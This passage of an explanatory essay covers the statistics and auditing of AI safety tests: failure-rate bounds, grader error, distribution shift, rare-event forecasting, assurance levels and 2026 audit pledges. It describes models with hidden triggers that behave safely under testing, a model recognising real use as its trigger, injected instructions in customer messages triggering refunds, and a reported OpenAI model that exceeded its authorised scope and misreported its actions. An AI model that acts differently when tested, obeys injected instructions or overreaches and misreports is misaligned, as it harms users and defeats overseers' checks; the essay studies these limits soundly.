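The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996, rounded up. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

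A test of one million conversations with no failures therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3 per million. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day, though the true number could be zero.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000 = 0.095). In a system that handles 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. A tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

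Most safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. The table gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate would pass with no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
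| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur also uses these figures to defend benchmarks against critics who call them worthless. If a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, seeing no failures on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3.

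The bound is looser when a tester checks for several kinds of failure. For 95 percent confidence about 20 kinds at once, the limit for each rises from about 3/n to 6/n. It is looser still if the tester needs more than one example to notice a problem. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They had about 700,000 conversations and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Finding none could therefore rule out only kinds that occurred at least about 29 times per million conversations, while 3/n would have given a limit of 4.3 per million.

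### What counts as a trial

The calculation assumes independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so they add less information than their number suggests. Kaur gives a standard correction:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 294, so the upper bound rises from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. This adjustment is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a model that accounts for the correlation directly.

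Prompts and answers are also different units. Anthropic's safety document for Claude 2 reported that the model had given an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The figures therefore support a bound on the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers, but not on the share of answers that are harmful, which is what matters to users. In nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

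### When the grader is wrong

A clean result means that the grader flagged nothing, which isn't the same as nothing going wrong. Suppose the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. If the true failure rate is p, the rate of flags q is:

q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this correction for detectors that inspect a model's internals, but the same algebra works for graders.

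If a grader catches 60 percent of failures and flags nothing in a million conversations, the upper bound is 3/0.6, or 5 failures per million. That raises the possible daily total from 300 to 500. If the grader can't recognise some kind of failure, the test gives no bound on it, however many conversations it includes.

False alarms make rare failures hard to count. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of failures, wrongly flags 100 good answers per million, and produces 180 flags per million. The formula gives about 100 real failures per million. If the false alarm rate is instead 150 per million, the estimate falls to about 38. People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but finding the failures the grader missed would require reading a million unflagged ones, which isn't feasible.

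Medical reviewers have the same problem. When a trial is reported to have found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### When use changes

The bound also assumes that the test conversations come from the same mix as the real ones. Total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. If Q gives the probability of each possible input in the test and P gives its probability in use, then:

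d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| for any set of inputs A

A distance d of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Suppose the test is 70 percent coding and 30 percent homework, and real use is 60 percent coding and 40 percent homework. If the questions within each group are the same in both, d is 0.10.

The inputs that make a model fail might be exactly those that became more common. If the model itself hasn't changed, this gives:

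failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the test + d

After a clean test, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n + d. With a million clean conversations and d = 0.01, it is 0.000003 + 0.01, or 10,003 failures per million. At 100 million conversations a day, that allows about a million failures a day, compared with 300 if d were zero. A clean test of a billion conversations would reduce the 300 to 0.3 but would not reduce the million that comes from d.

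This is the worst case, in which the model fails in every added conversation. In a milder case, new kinds of conversation make up 1 percent of use, and the model fails in one in a thousand of them. That adds 10 failures per million conversations, or 1,000 a day, which is still more than three times the original bound.

Measuring d is difficult because almost every conversation is unique. Sorting conversations into categories gives a minimum value for d, because it misses differences within each category. If questions about personal crises rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of use, d is at least 0.009.

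A detector that distinguishes tests from real use also gives a minimum for d. In the OpenAI study, the detector labelled every SWE-Bench transcript a test but only 5.38 percent of real conversations, so d between the two was at least about 0.95. Passing that benchmark therefore puts almost no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. For simulated conversations, the minimum was 0.0026, which is still hundreds of times larger than 3 per million.

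Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On two measures of wording and meaning, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference is partly deliberate because the benchmarks imitate attackers. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks.

### Attackers who keep trying

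Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so the failure rate among random users doesn't predict the rate among attackers. A prompt that breaks a model's safeguards might turn up once in 10 million ordinary conversations, but someone who finds it can use it every day and post it online.

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer without a clever prompt, by repeating the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6 percent of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

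Rewording can matter even more. The researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request asking how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 19 percent chance with one of the rewrites.

Testers can hire people to attack the model before release, but they shouldn't count every prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the previous answer, has completed one trial. Kaur would count a second trial only if the expert, or preferably someone else, started again from the beginning.

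A single attack attempt can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the evidence favours safety by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the attack succeeded against 90 percent of both groups, its failure would provide no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the real rates by trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

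### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without running billions of conversations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that two approaches beat random sampling on small models. The better one, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for that.

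Angell and colleagues apply this idea to harmful answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × original model's probability / altered model's probability]

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and each harmful answer was 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original model. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones.

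The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and its estimates generally matched. But it requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have, and it relies on an AI judge that can make mistakes. It could also miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so they are weak evidence about agents.

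In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. They estimated each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even if the sampled answer was safe. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to the size of the full deployment.

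For example, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent's size shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then have about a one-in-60 chance of producing harm, compared with about one in 10,000 for the riskiest in the first 1,000.

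When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest prompt, 72 percent of forecasts were that close across all the settings they tried. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but too imprecise to certify safety, because a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. In most of these tests the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

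The researchers also assumed that the test and deployment prompts came from the same mix, and they excluded attackers who adapt to the model. Their method can make a small test as informative as a larger one, but it does not reduce d.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance of still rarer events by breaking each one into a series of likelier steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, which is common enough to sample. The paper tests this method on models with one to four layers, estimating the chance that a particular token would be the model's top choice. The method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were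 penalized much more heavily, which is probably the more relevant case for a catastrophic failure.

### What testing from outside cannot settle

Some failures could escape any practical test based only on a model's answers. Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains a hidden trigger. The trigger can be something ordinary, such as snow. A self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather may go to a buyer who drives in snow every day.

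Suppose a random test input has a chance ε of containing the trigger, while an input in real use has a chance δ. L is the difference between the model's failure rates with and without the trigger. After m random tests, an evaluator estimates the failure rate in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a safe or unsafe model for which the average error is at least:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

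The last factor is the chance that no test input contains the trigger. If none does, the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, so no analysis of those answers can distinguish them. Suppose the trigger always causes a failure and appears in one test input per million but in 1 percent of real use. After 100,000 tests, the average error can still be at least 0.23 percentage points, or 2,300 failures per million. After a clean test of that size, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of only 30 per million.

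More tests help if the trigger is not too rare. It takes 2,996 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding a trigger that appears in one test input per thousand. But if a model can recognise real use, real use itself can be the trigger. Then ε is close to 0 and δ is close to 1, and adding more tests that the model can recognise as tests helps very little.

Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Srivastava shows that if the triggers are scattered at random, an evaluator's chance of finding one in m tries is at most mε, whatever strategy they use.

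These results show that a clean test from outside can't rule out a hidden trigger unless the tester has some other reason to think the test would have activated it. They are worst-case results about specially constructed models, and they don't show that ordinary models contain such triggers. Real triggers may also leave clues that a skilled tester can follow.

### Failures that are not on a list

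Water regulators also have to rely on small samples. If a utility takes 20 random samples in a month and finds no coliform bacteria, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of contaminated samples is about 14 percent. Sampling this small would be poor protection on its own, which is one reason utilities also monitor disinfection.

Chemical tests are more informative because they measure an amount. If an arsenic reading is a tenth of the legal limit, the regulator knows that the water passed by a wide margin. A count of zero failures in an AI test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. The probabilities that Jones and colleagues estimate for each prompt are more like an arsenic reading, because they can reveal a rising risk before anyone sees a harmful answer.

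The larger difference is that water regulators test for a list of substances. The list can be incomplete, as it was in the Minnesota city that passed its coliform tests while *Legionella* grew in its buildings. But water has a narrow purpose, and scientists can study how much of each listed substance harms people and then set a limit. A general-purpose model can write software, advise a patient or negotiate a contract, and nobody can list in advance every way it might do those things badly.

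Vadlamani and colleagues point out that environmental law has specifications for particular uses, while much work on AI safety still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Without a specification, a tester can't say which failures a clean result excludes. The 3/n bound applies only to failures that the grader would have recognised, so finding no hate speech in a million conversations puts no bound on the rate of invented legal citations. Developers can add failures to their lists as they discover them, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking, but each addition needs its own grader and count.

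## Auditing the checks and keeping the finding current

A company can report a test result truthfully and still leave a buyer unsure which version of the model it tested, whether it dropped any bad results, and whether a later update has made the result out of date. An auditor tries to settle these questions and say how long the answers will stay valid.

### The audit as a procedure

Suppose an online furniture shop is about to launch a customer-service assistant built on another company's model. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, and it can look up an order but can't change one. The shop says the assistant is accurate and hires an auditor to check. (The figures in this example are made up.)

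1. The auditor fixes the claim. "Accurate" is too vague to check, so she and the shop agree on a narrower statement: the assistant misstates the returns policy in fewer than 1 percent of chats.
2. She identifies what the shop tested. She records the dated version of the model, the company that hosts it, the system prompt, the randomness settings, the policy documents the assistant reads and the tools it can use.
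3. She checks that the shop ran the test as it reported. The shop gave the assistant 1,000 questions from its old chatbot's logs, and an automated grader found four misstatements. The auditor rereads all 1,000 answers, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, and finds two more. She also asks whether anyone removed results, as officials did in Flint.
4. She judges whether the test resembled the intended use. The questions came from real customers, but the shop had left out every chat that included a photo, about 15 percent of the total. Her finding can't cover those.
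5. She lists the conditions on which the finding depends. These are the version and settings she recorded, the returns policy itself, and roughly the same mix of questions from customers.
6. She names the changes that end the finding's validity, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or a new tool. She also sets an expiry date six months away, because customers can start asking different questions without the shop changing anything.
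7. After the launch, she compares the forecast with real use. If a random sample of 1,000 real chats contains 25 misstatements, the test missed something, and she has to find out what.

Rereading the answers changed the conclusion. With four errors in 1,000, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 0.9 percent, which supports the shop's claim. With six, the auditor can confirm only that the rate is below about 1.2 percent.

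Deciding what claim to test is harder for a general-purpose model, which has far too many uses to test them all. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, starts from "critical user journeys", each made up of a kind of user, a goal and the steps the user takes to reach it. If a member of the public types in her symptoms, the main danger is that the model won't tell her to seek urgent care, while for a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's notes, it is that the model will invent or omit a fact. The same model therefore needs a separate claim for each journey, and the framework has clinicians and developers set the pass marks together instead of using one cutoff for everything.

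Identifying the version can also be hard. A system prompt is a text file, which anyone can compare with a saved copy, but the shop can't inspect a model on another company's server. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with enough access develop a statistical signature of the model, a pattern in its answers that they can then look for in the live product.

Readers may think even a well-run audit covered more than it did, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a developer's best-known chatbot while a riskier version runs inside the company with wider permissions, or test a private copy of the product whose filters differ from those of the live one. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help when software chains many smaller steps together. A company that protects its public service well may still leave its stored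 weights poorly secured.

### Four levels of assurance

To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

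The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an API, some internal information | Deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | Achievable, with early pilots done |
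| 2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

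These levels describe confidence in a finding, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At level 1, she mostly trusts the company's statements. She might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the live model is the one she examined. Level 4 aims to rule out deliberate deception. Rival governments might need that level of assurance before relying on an agreement about AI.

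Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Level 1 is therefore the only level with a documented track record. Among the first such audits, the paper counts a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The forecast date for level 2 has passed, but that doesn't show that anyone has completed a level 2 audit. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible in January, and their forecast dates assumed large investments soon afterwards. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems and may benefit if demand for audits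 grows, but they are frank about how little a level 1 audit can establish.

### Findings that lapse

An audit report is usually dated, but people go on citing it after the system has changed. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes this "compliance fiction" as the illusion that a system that met the rules when it was assessed still meets them later.

Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate instead. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model. It would also specify which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would automatically lose some or all of its standing until an auditor reviewed it.

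How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors might examine them once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the live system's behaviour and settings.

Other industries have similar rules. An aviation company must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements, and US water utilities must seek approval before they significantly change their treatment. Treatment plants rarely switch disinfectants, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly within a year.

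Nobody has yet agreed how much a model must change before it needs a new review. If the threshold is too low, certificates will be under review most of the time and buyers will learn to ignore the warning. If it is too high, a certificate could stay valid after the model has become dangerous. The problem is easier if a change invalidates only the findings that depend on what changed.

### Three changes to the assistant

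After the furniture shop's auditor reports several findings, the system changes three times. In spring, the shop rewrites the system prompt to make the answers warmer and shorter. In summer, it gives the assistant a tool that pays refunds of up to $100. In autumn, the developer updates the model but keeps its name. The table covers each change separately.

| Finding | New prompt | Payment tool | Model update |
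|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.2% of answers misstate the returns policy | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| The assistant can't move money | Survives | No longer true | Survives |
| The model lacks the knowledge to help make a chemical weapon | Survives | Survives | Lapses |
| The logs record every chat and tool call | Survives | Lapses until someone checks the new tool | Survives |
| On 2 March, six of 1,000 answers misstated the policy | Survives | Survives | Survives |

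A shorter answer under the new prompt might leave out the 14-day limit on mattresses, when everything else has 30 days. The old error rate doesn't measure how often this happens, so the shop has to run its 1,000 questions again. The assistant still can't move money, because ordinary software enforces its permissions whatever the model writes.

The returns answers also need retesting, because the payment tool's description becomes part of the model's input. But the tool's main effect is that a previously harmless weakness could now let an attacker trigger refunds. Suppose the auditor hid instructions in 300 customer messages and the assistant followed 30 of them. In March, the worst result was a strange answer. If the rate is still 10 percent after the change, an attacker who sends 1,000 such messages could trigger about 100 refunds, worth up to $10,000.

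The shop can reduce that risk with software that refunds only the card used for the purchase, and only once per order. An auditor can test this limit directly, and her finding would still hold after the autumn update as long as the refund software stayed the same. Any finding about how often the model resists such instructions would be out of date after the update.

A model update makes every earlier finding about what the model knows or how it behaves out of date. The shop may not hear about the update, so it should buy access to a fixed, dated version if the developer offers one. It can then test the replacement before switching.

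The finding about 2 March stays true because it describes the past. It becomes misleading if the shop restates it on its website as "our assistant is 99.4 percent accurate".

### Auditing as continuous measurement

Vadlamani and colleagues would replace the single verdict with continuous monitoring. They treat an audit as the statistical problem of estimating, from noisy and incomplete evidence, the risk that a system in use is breaking a stated rule.

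The rule for the shop might be that fewer than 1 percent of chats contain a misstatement. Each week, staff would grade a random sample of chats and calculate a range for the true rate. If the whole range were above 1 percent, they would raise an alarm, and the developers would use the result in their next update.

Checking repeatedly requires stronger evidence than checking once. If each weekly check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequential decisions, some of which limit the total chance of error regardless of the number of checks. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test a complete monitoring system on a live product.

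It also leaves open what the rule should say. Fairness has some numerical standards, but safety has no comparable general standard. One fairness standard is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which officials generally look for discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's.

People may still disagree even when there is a numerical standard. Some US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, whether a given rating corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

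Both claims can be true of the same results. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high-risk, but don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating | 40% | 10% |

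The tool treats the groups equally by Northpointe's kind of measure, but not by ProPublica's. Among people who won't reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to get a high-risk rating. More data would make both figures more precise, but it can't show which measure an auditor should use.

The furniture shop has a smaller version of this problem. If a customer asks about returning a mattress and the assistant replies that "most items" have a 30-day limit, one grader may call the answer correct and another a misstatement. The shop has to decide which it is before the weekly figure means anything. Vadlamani and colleagues think specialists will have to write separate definitions for each field. That seems realistic for returns policies, but a general-purpose model would need a very long list of definitions.

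### Measuring after release

A random sample of real conversations avoids the difference between test conditions and actual use, at least for the period it covers. Complaints are a poor substitute, because many misled customers never learn that the answer was wrong. If the assistant handles 10,000 chats a day and misstates the policy in 60, and one misled customer in 20 complains, the shop receives three complaints a day.

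The shop may want to sample more heavily where errors are likely, much as water utilities favour homes with lead pipes. Suppose 10 percent of chats concern refunds. Staff grade 500 of these and 500 others, and find error rates of 4 percent and 0.2 percent. Pooling the two samples gives 2.1 percent, but the rate across all chats is:

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%

The pooled figure would put the shop over its 1 percent limit, although the true rate is probably well below it. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore explain how they chose the sample.

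#### Automated graders

People can't read 10,000 chats a day, so companies use other models as graders. Dussert tested four small models on 49 annotated answers, using checklists of yes-or-no questions about legal and accessibility requirements. The models agreed with the annotations between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

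These models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the test covered only 49 answers, so the results are weak evidence about larger graders. The test used small models because an organisation with strict privacy duties may not want to send its conversations to an outside company for grading, and may have to accept a less reliable grader as a result. Dussert suggests using several graders and having a person review the cases where they disagree. That would catch some errors, but not those that all the graders share.

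Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend checking graders against human experts and preferably using a grader from a different family than the model it grades. Dussert cites a study of job applications in which models systematically favoured those written by a model from their own family.

#### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures too rare to show up in a random sample. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the White House's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to report incidents. But a count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, and a company that looks harder for incidents may report more. Records of waterborne outbreaks have the same weakness. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and reports of serious harm are enough on their own to monitor AI in health.

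#### Privacy and outside access

The best evidence is often private. A developer may have the conversation in which a patient asked about chest pain, while only a hospital has a record of what happened to her. Neither can easily share what it has, and the law may forbid them to.

Outside auditors usually see even less. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access to a model than ordinary customers. Assessments were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to repeat them. Companies' safety documents often left out the evaluation methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

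Auditors could work inside a secure environment that lets them run tests and take away only the results. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such arrangement, though only on small systems that the public doesn't use. The environment should also stop the company being audited from seeing the tests, because the company could train its next model to pass them.

#### Cost and speed compared with tap sampling

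Grading a chat can be much cheaper than testing a bottle of tap water. Suppose a laboratory charges $50 to measure lead in one bottle. A large city that takes two bottles from each of 100 homes would pay $10,000 per round, plus the cost of reaching the homes. If an automated grader costs one cent per chat, the furniture shop could grade all 10,000 of its daily chats for $100. Paying a person $30 an hour to reread 1,000 of them would cost another $1,000.

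Grading is also faster than lead testing. Utilities usually wait months between rounds of lead sampling, and a laboratory then needs time to analyze each bottle. A grader can flag a chat within seconds, which is closer to the speed of a chlorine meter in a water main.

The laboratory measures lead directly and can check its instruments against a reference sample, while a grader gives an opinion about an answer. Most of the cost of an AI audit comes from the experts and access needed to decide whether such opinions are right. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would pay for 30 rounds of the city's sample bottles. Researchers have also shown that screening training data and monitoring models in production can both miss problems.

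### Outside audits in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

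The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement that the six companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. The companies must also announce by that date how they will put their controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

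These remain pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could also meet the pledge to hire an auditor with anything from a three-week test through an API to several years of full access. The standards are due a month after the auditors, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to check against. If each company writes its own standard, six clean reports could each mean something different. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help.

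*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body to test advanced models before release.

People also disagree about who can be trusted to audit AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules, but Brundage and colleagues share the concern. They propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns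 that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

The companies will choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could do much of the rest under public supervision.

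In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its income. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay under those limits. If its only clients were the six companies and it earned the same from each, each would provide about 17 percent. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

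## Deciding what must be caught before release and who answers afterwards

The history of water treatment is the best evidence for checking at the source. Treatment helped cut Pittsburgh's typhoid death rate from 158 per 100,000 people to 5. In a city of 500,000, that is a drop from 790 deaths a year to 25. In Cincinnati, typhoid cases and deaths fell more than tenfold between 1898 and 1928. The National Research Council attributes this decline to sand filtration, chlorination and drinking water standards.

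Tap tests could not have achieved this, because their results come after the family has drunk the water. Treatment at the plant protected every home on the network, whether or not anyone there had thought about testing.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A check before release is worth most when nobody can reverse the harm afterwards. As a rough model:

total harm = h × (D + W)

The total harm from a flaw is h × (D + W), where h is the harm it causes each day, D is the number of days until someone notices it, and W is the number of days it takes to withdraw the product. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot causes 10 serious harms a day, staff notice it after 20 days, and they need 2 more to restore the old version. The total is 10 × (20 + 2) = 220 serious harms. OpenAI could start withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release because the model ran on servers it controlled.

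Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. If downloaded copies account for 5 percent of the harm in this example, they cause 0.5 serious harms a day, or about 180 a year, for as long as anyone runs them. Better monitoring would shorten D, but W would be infinite. Some harm is permanent even if W is zero. For example, shutting down a model won't stop an epidemic it has already helped someone start.

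Testing before release therefore most needs to catch failures that are severe, irreversible and caused by the model itself, such as giving someone the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Monitoring after release may be enough for an assistant that misstates a returns policy, because the shop can apologise and pay the refund.

A severe failure may also be too rare for an affordable test to find. A company can then release the model in stages. If it starts with 1 percent of users, a failure that would have happened ten times a day happens about once every ten days. Staff may need to see just as many cases before they recognise the problem, so staging doesn't reduce the harm done by then, but fewer cases follow while they investigate. Staged release does not work for published weights, because anyone can copy them on the first day.

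### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was due in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that one tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other tested how it reported its own actions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites similar New York Times reporting.

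These faults are worse in combination. An agent that exceeds its instructions does damage, which raises h in the formula. If it also misreports what it did, the deployer takes longer to find out, which raises D. That is a good reason to catch both faults before release instead of relying on customers to notice them.

This case shows that a check before release can change a decision, even when a company has a launch planned. It is weaker evidence that such checks work reliably. OpenAI set the standard and decided whether the model had met it, and outsiders can't tell how close earlier models came to failing. A model that hid the same faults during testing might have passed. Still, the decision seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

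### Why release may be too late

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objects to relying on this kind of check. Under what he calls the product safety model, a company builds an AI system, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This works for car brakes, which endanger the public only once the car is on the road. He argues that it fails for advanced AI because nobody can reliably evaluate the finished system, and because the system may do harm before its release.

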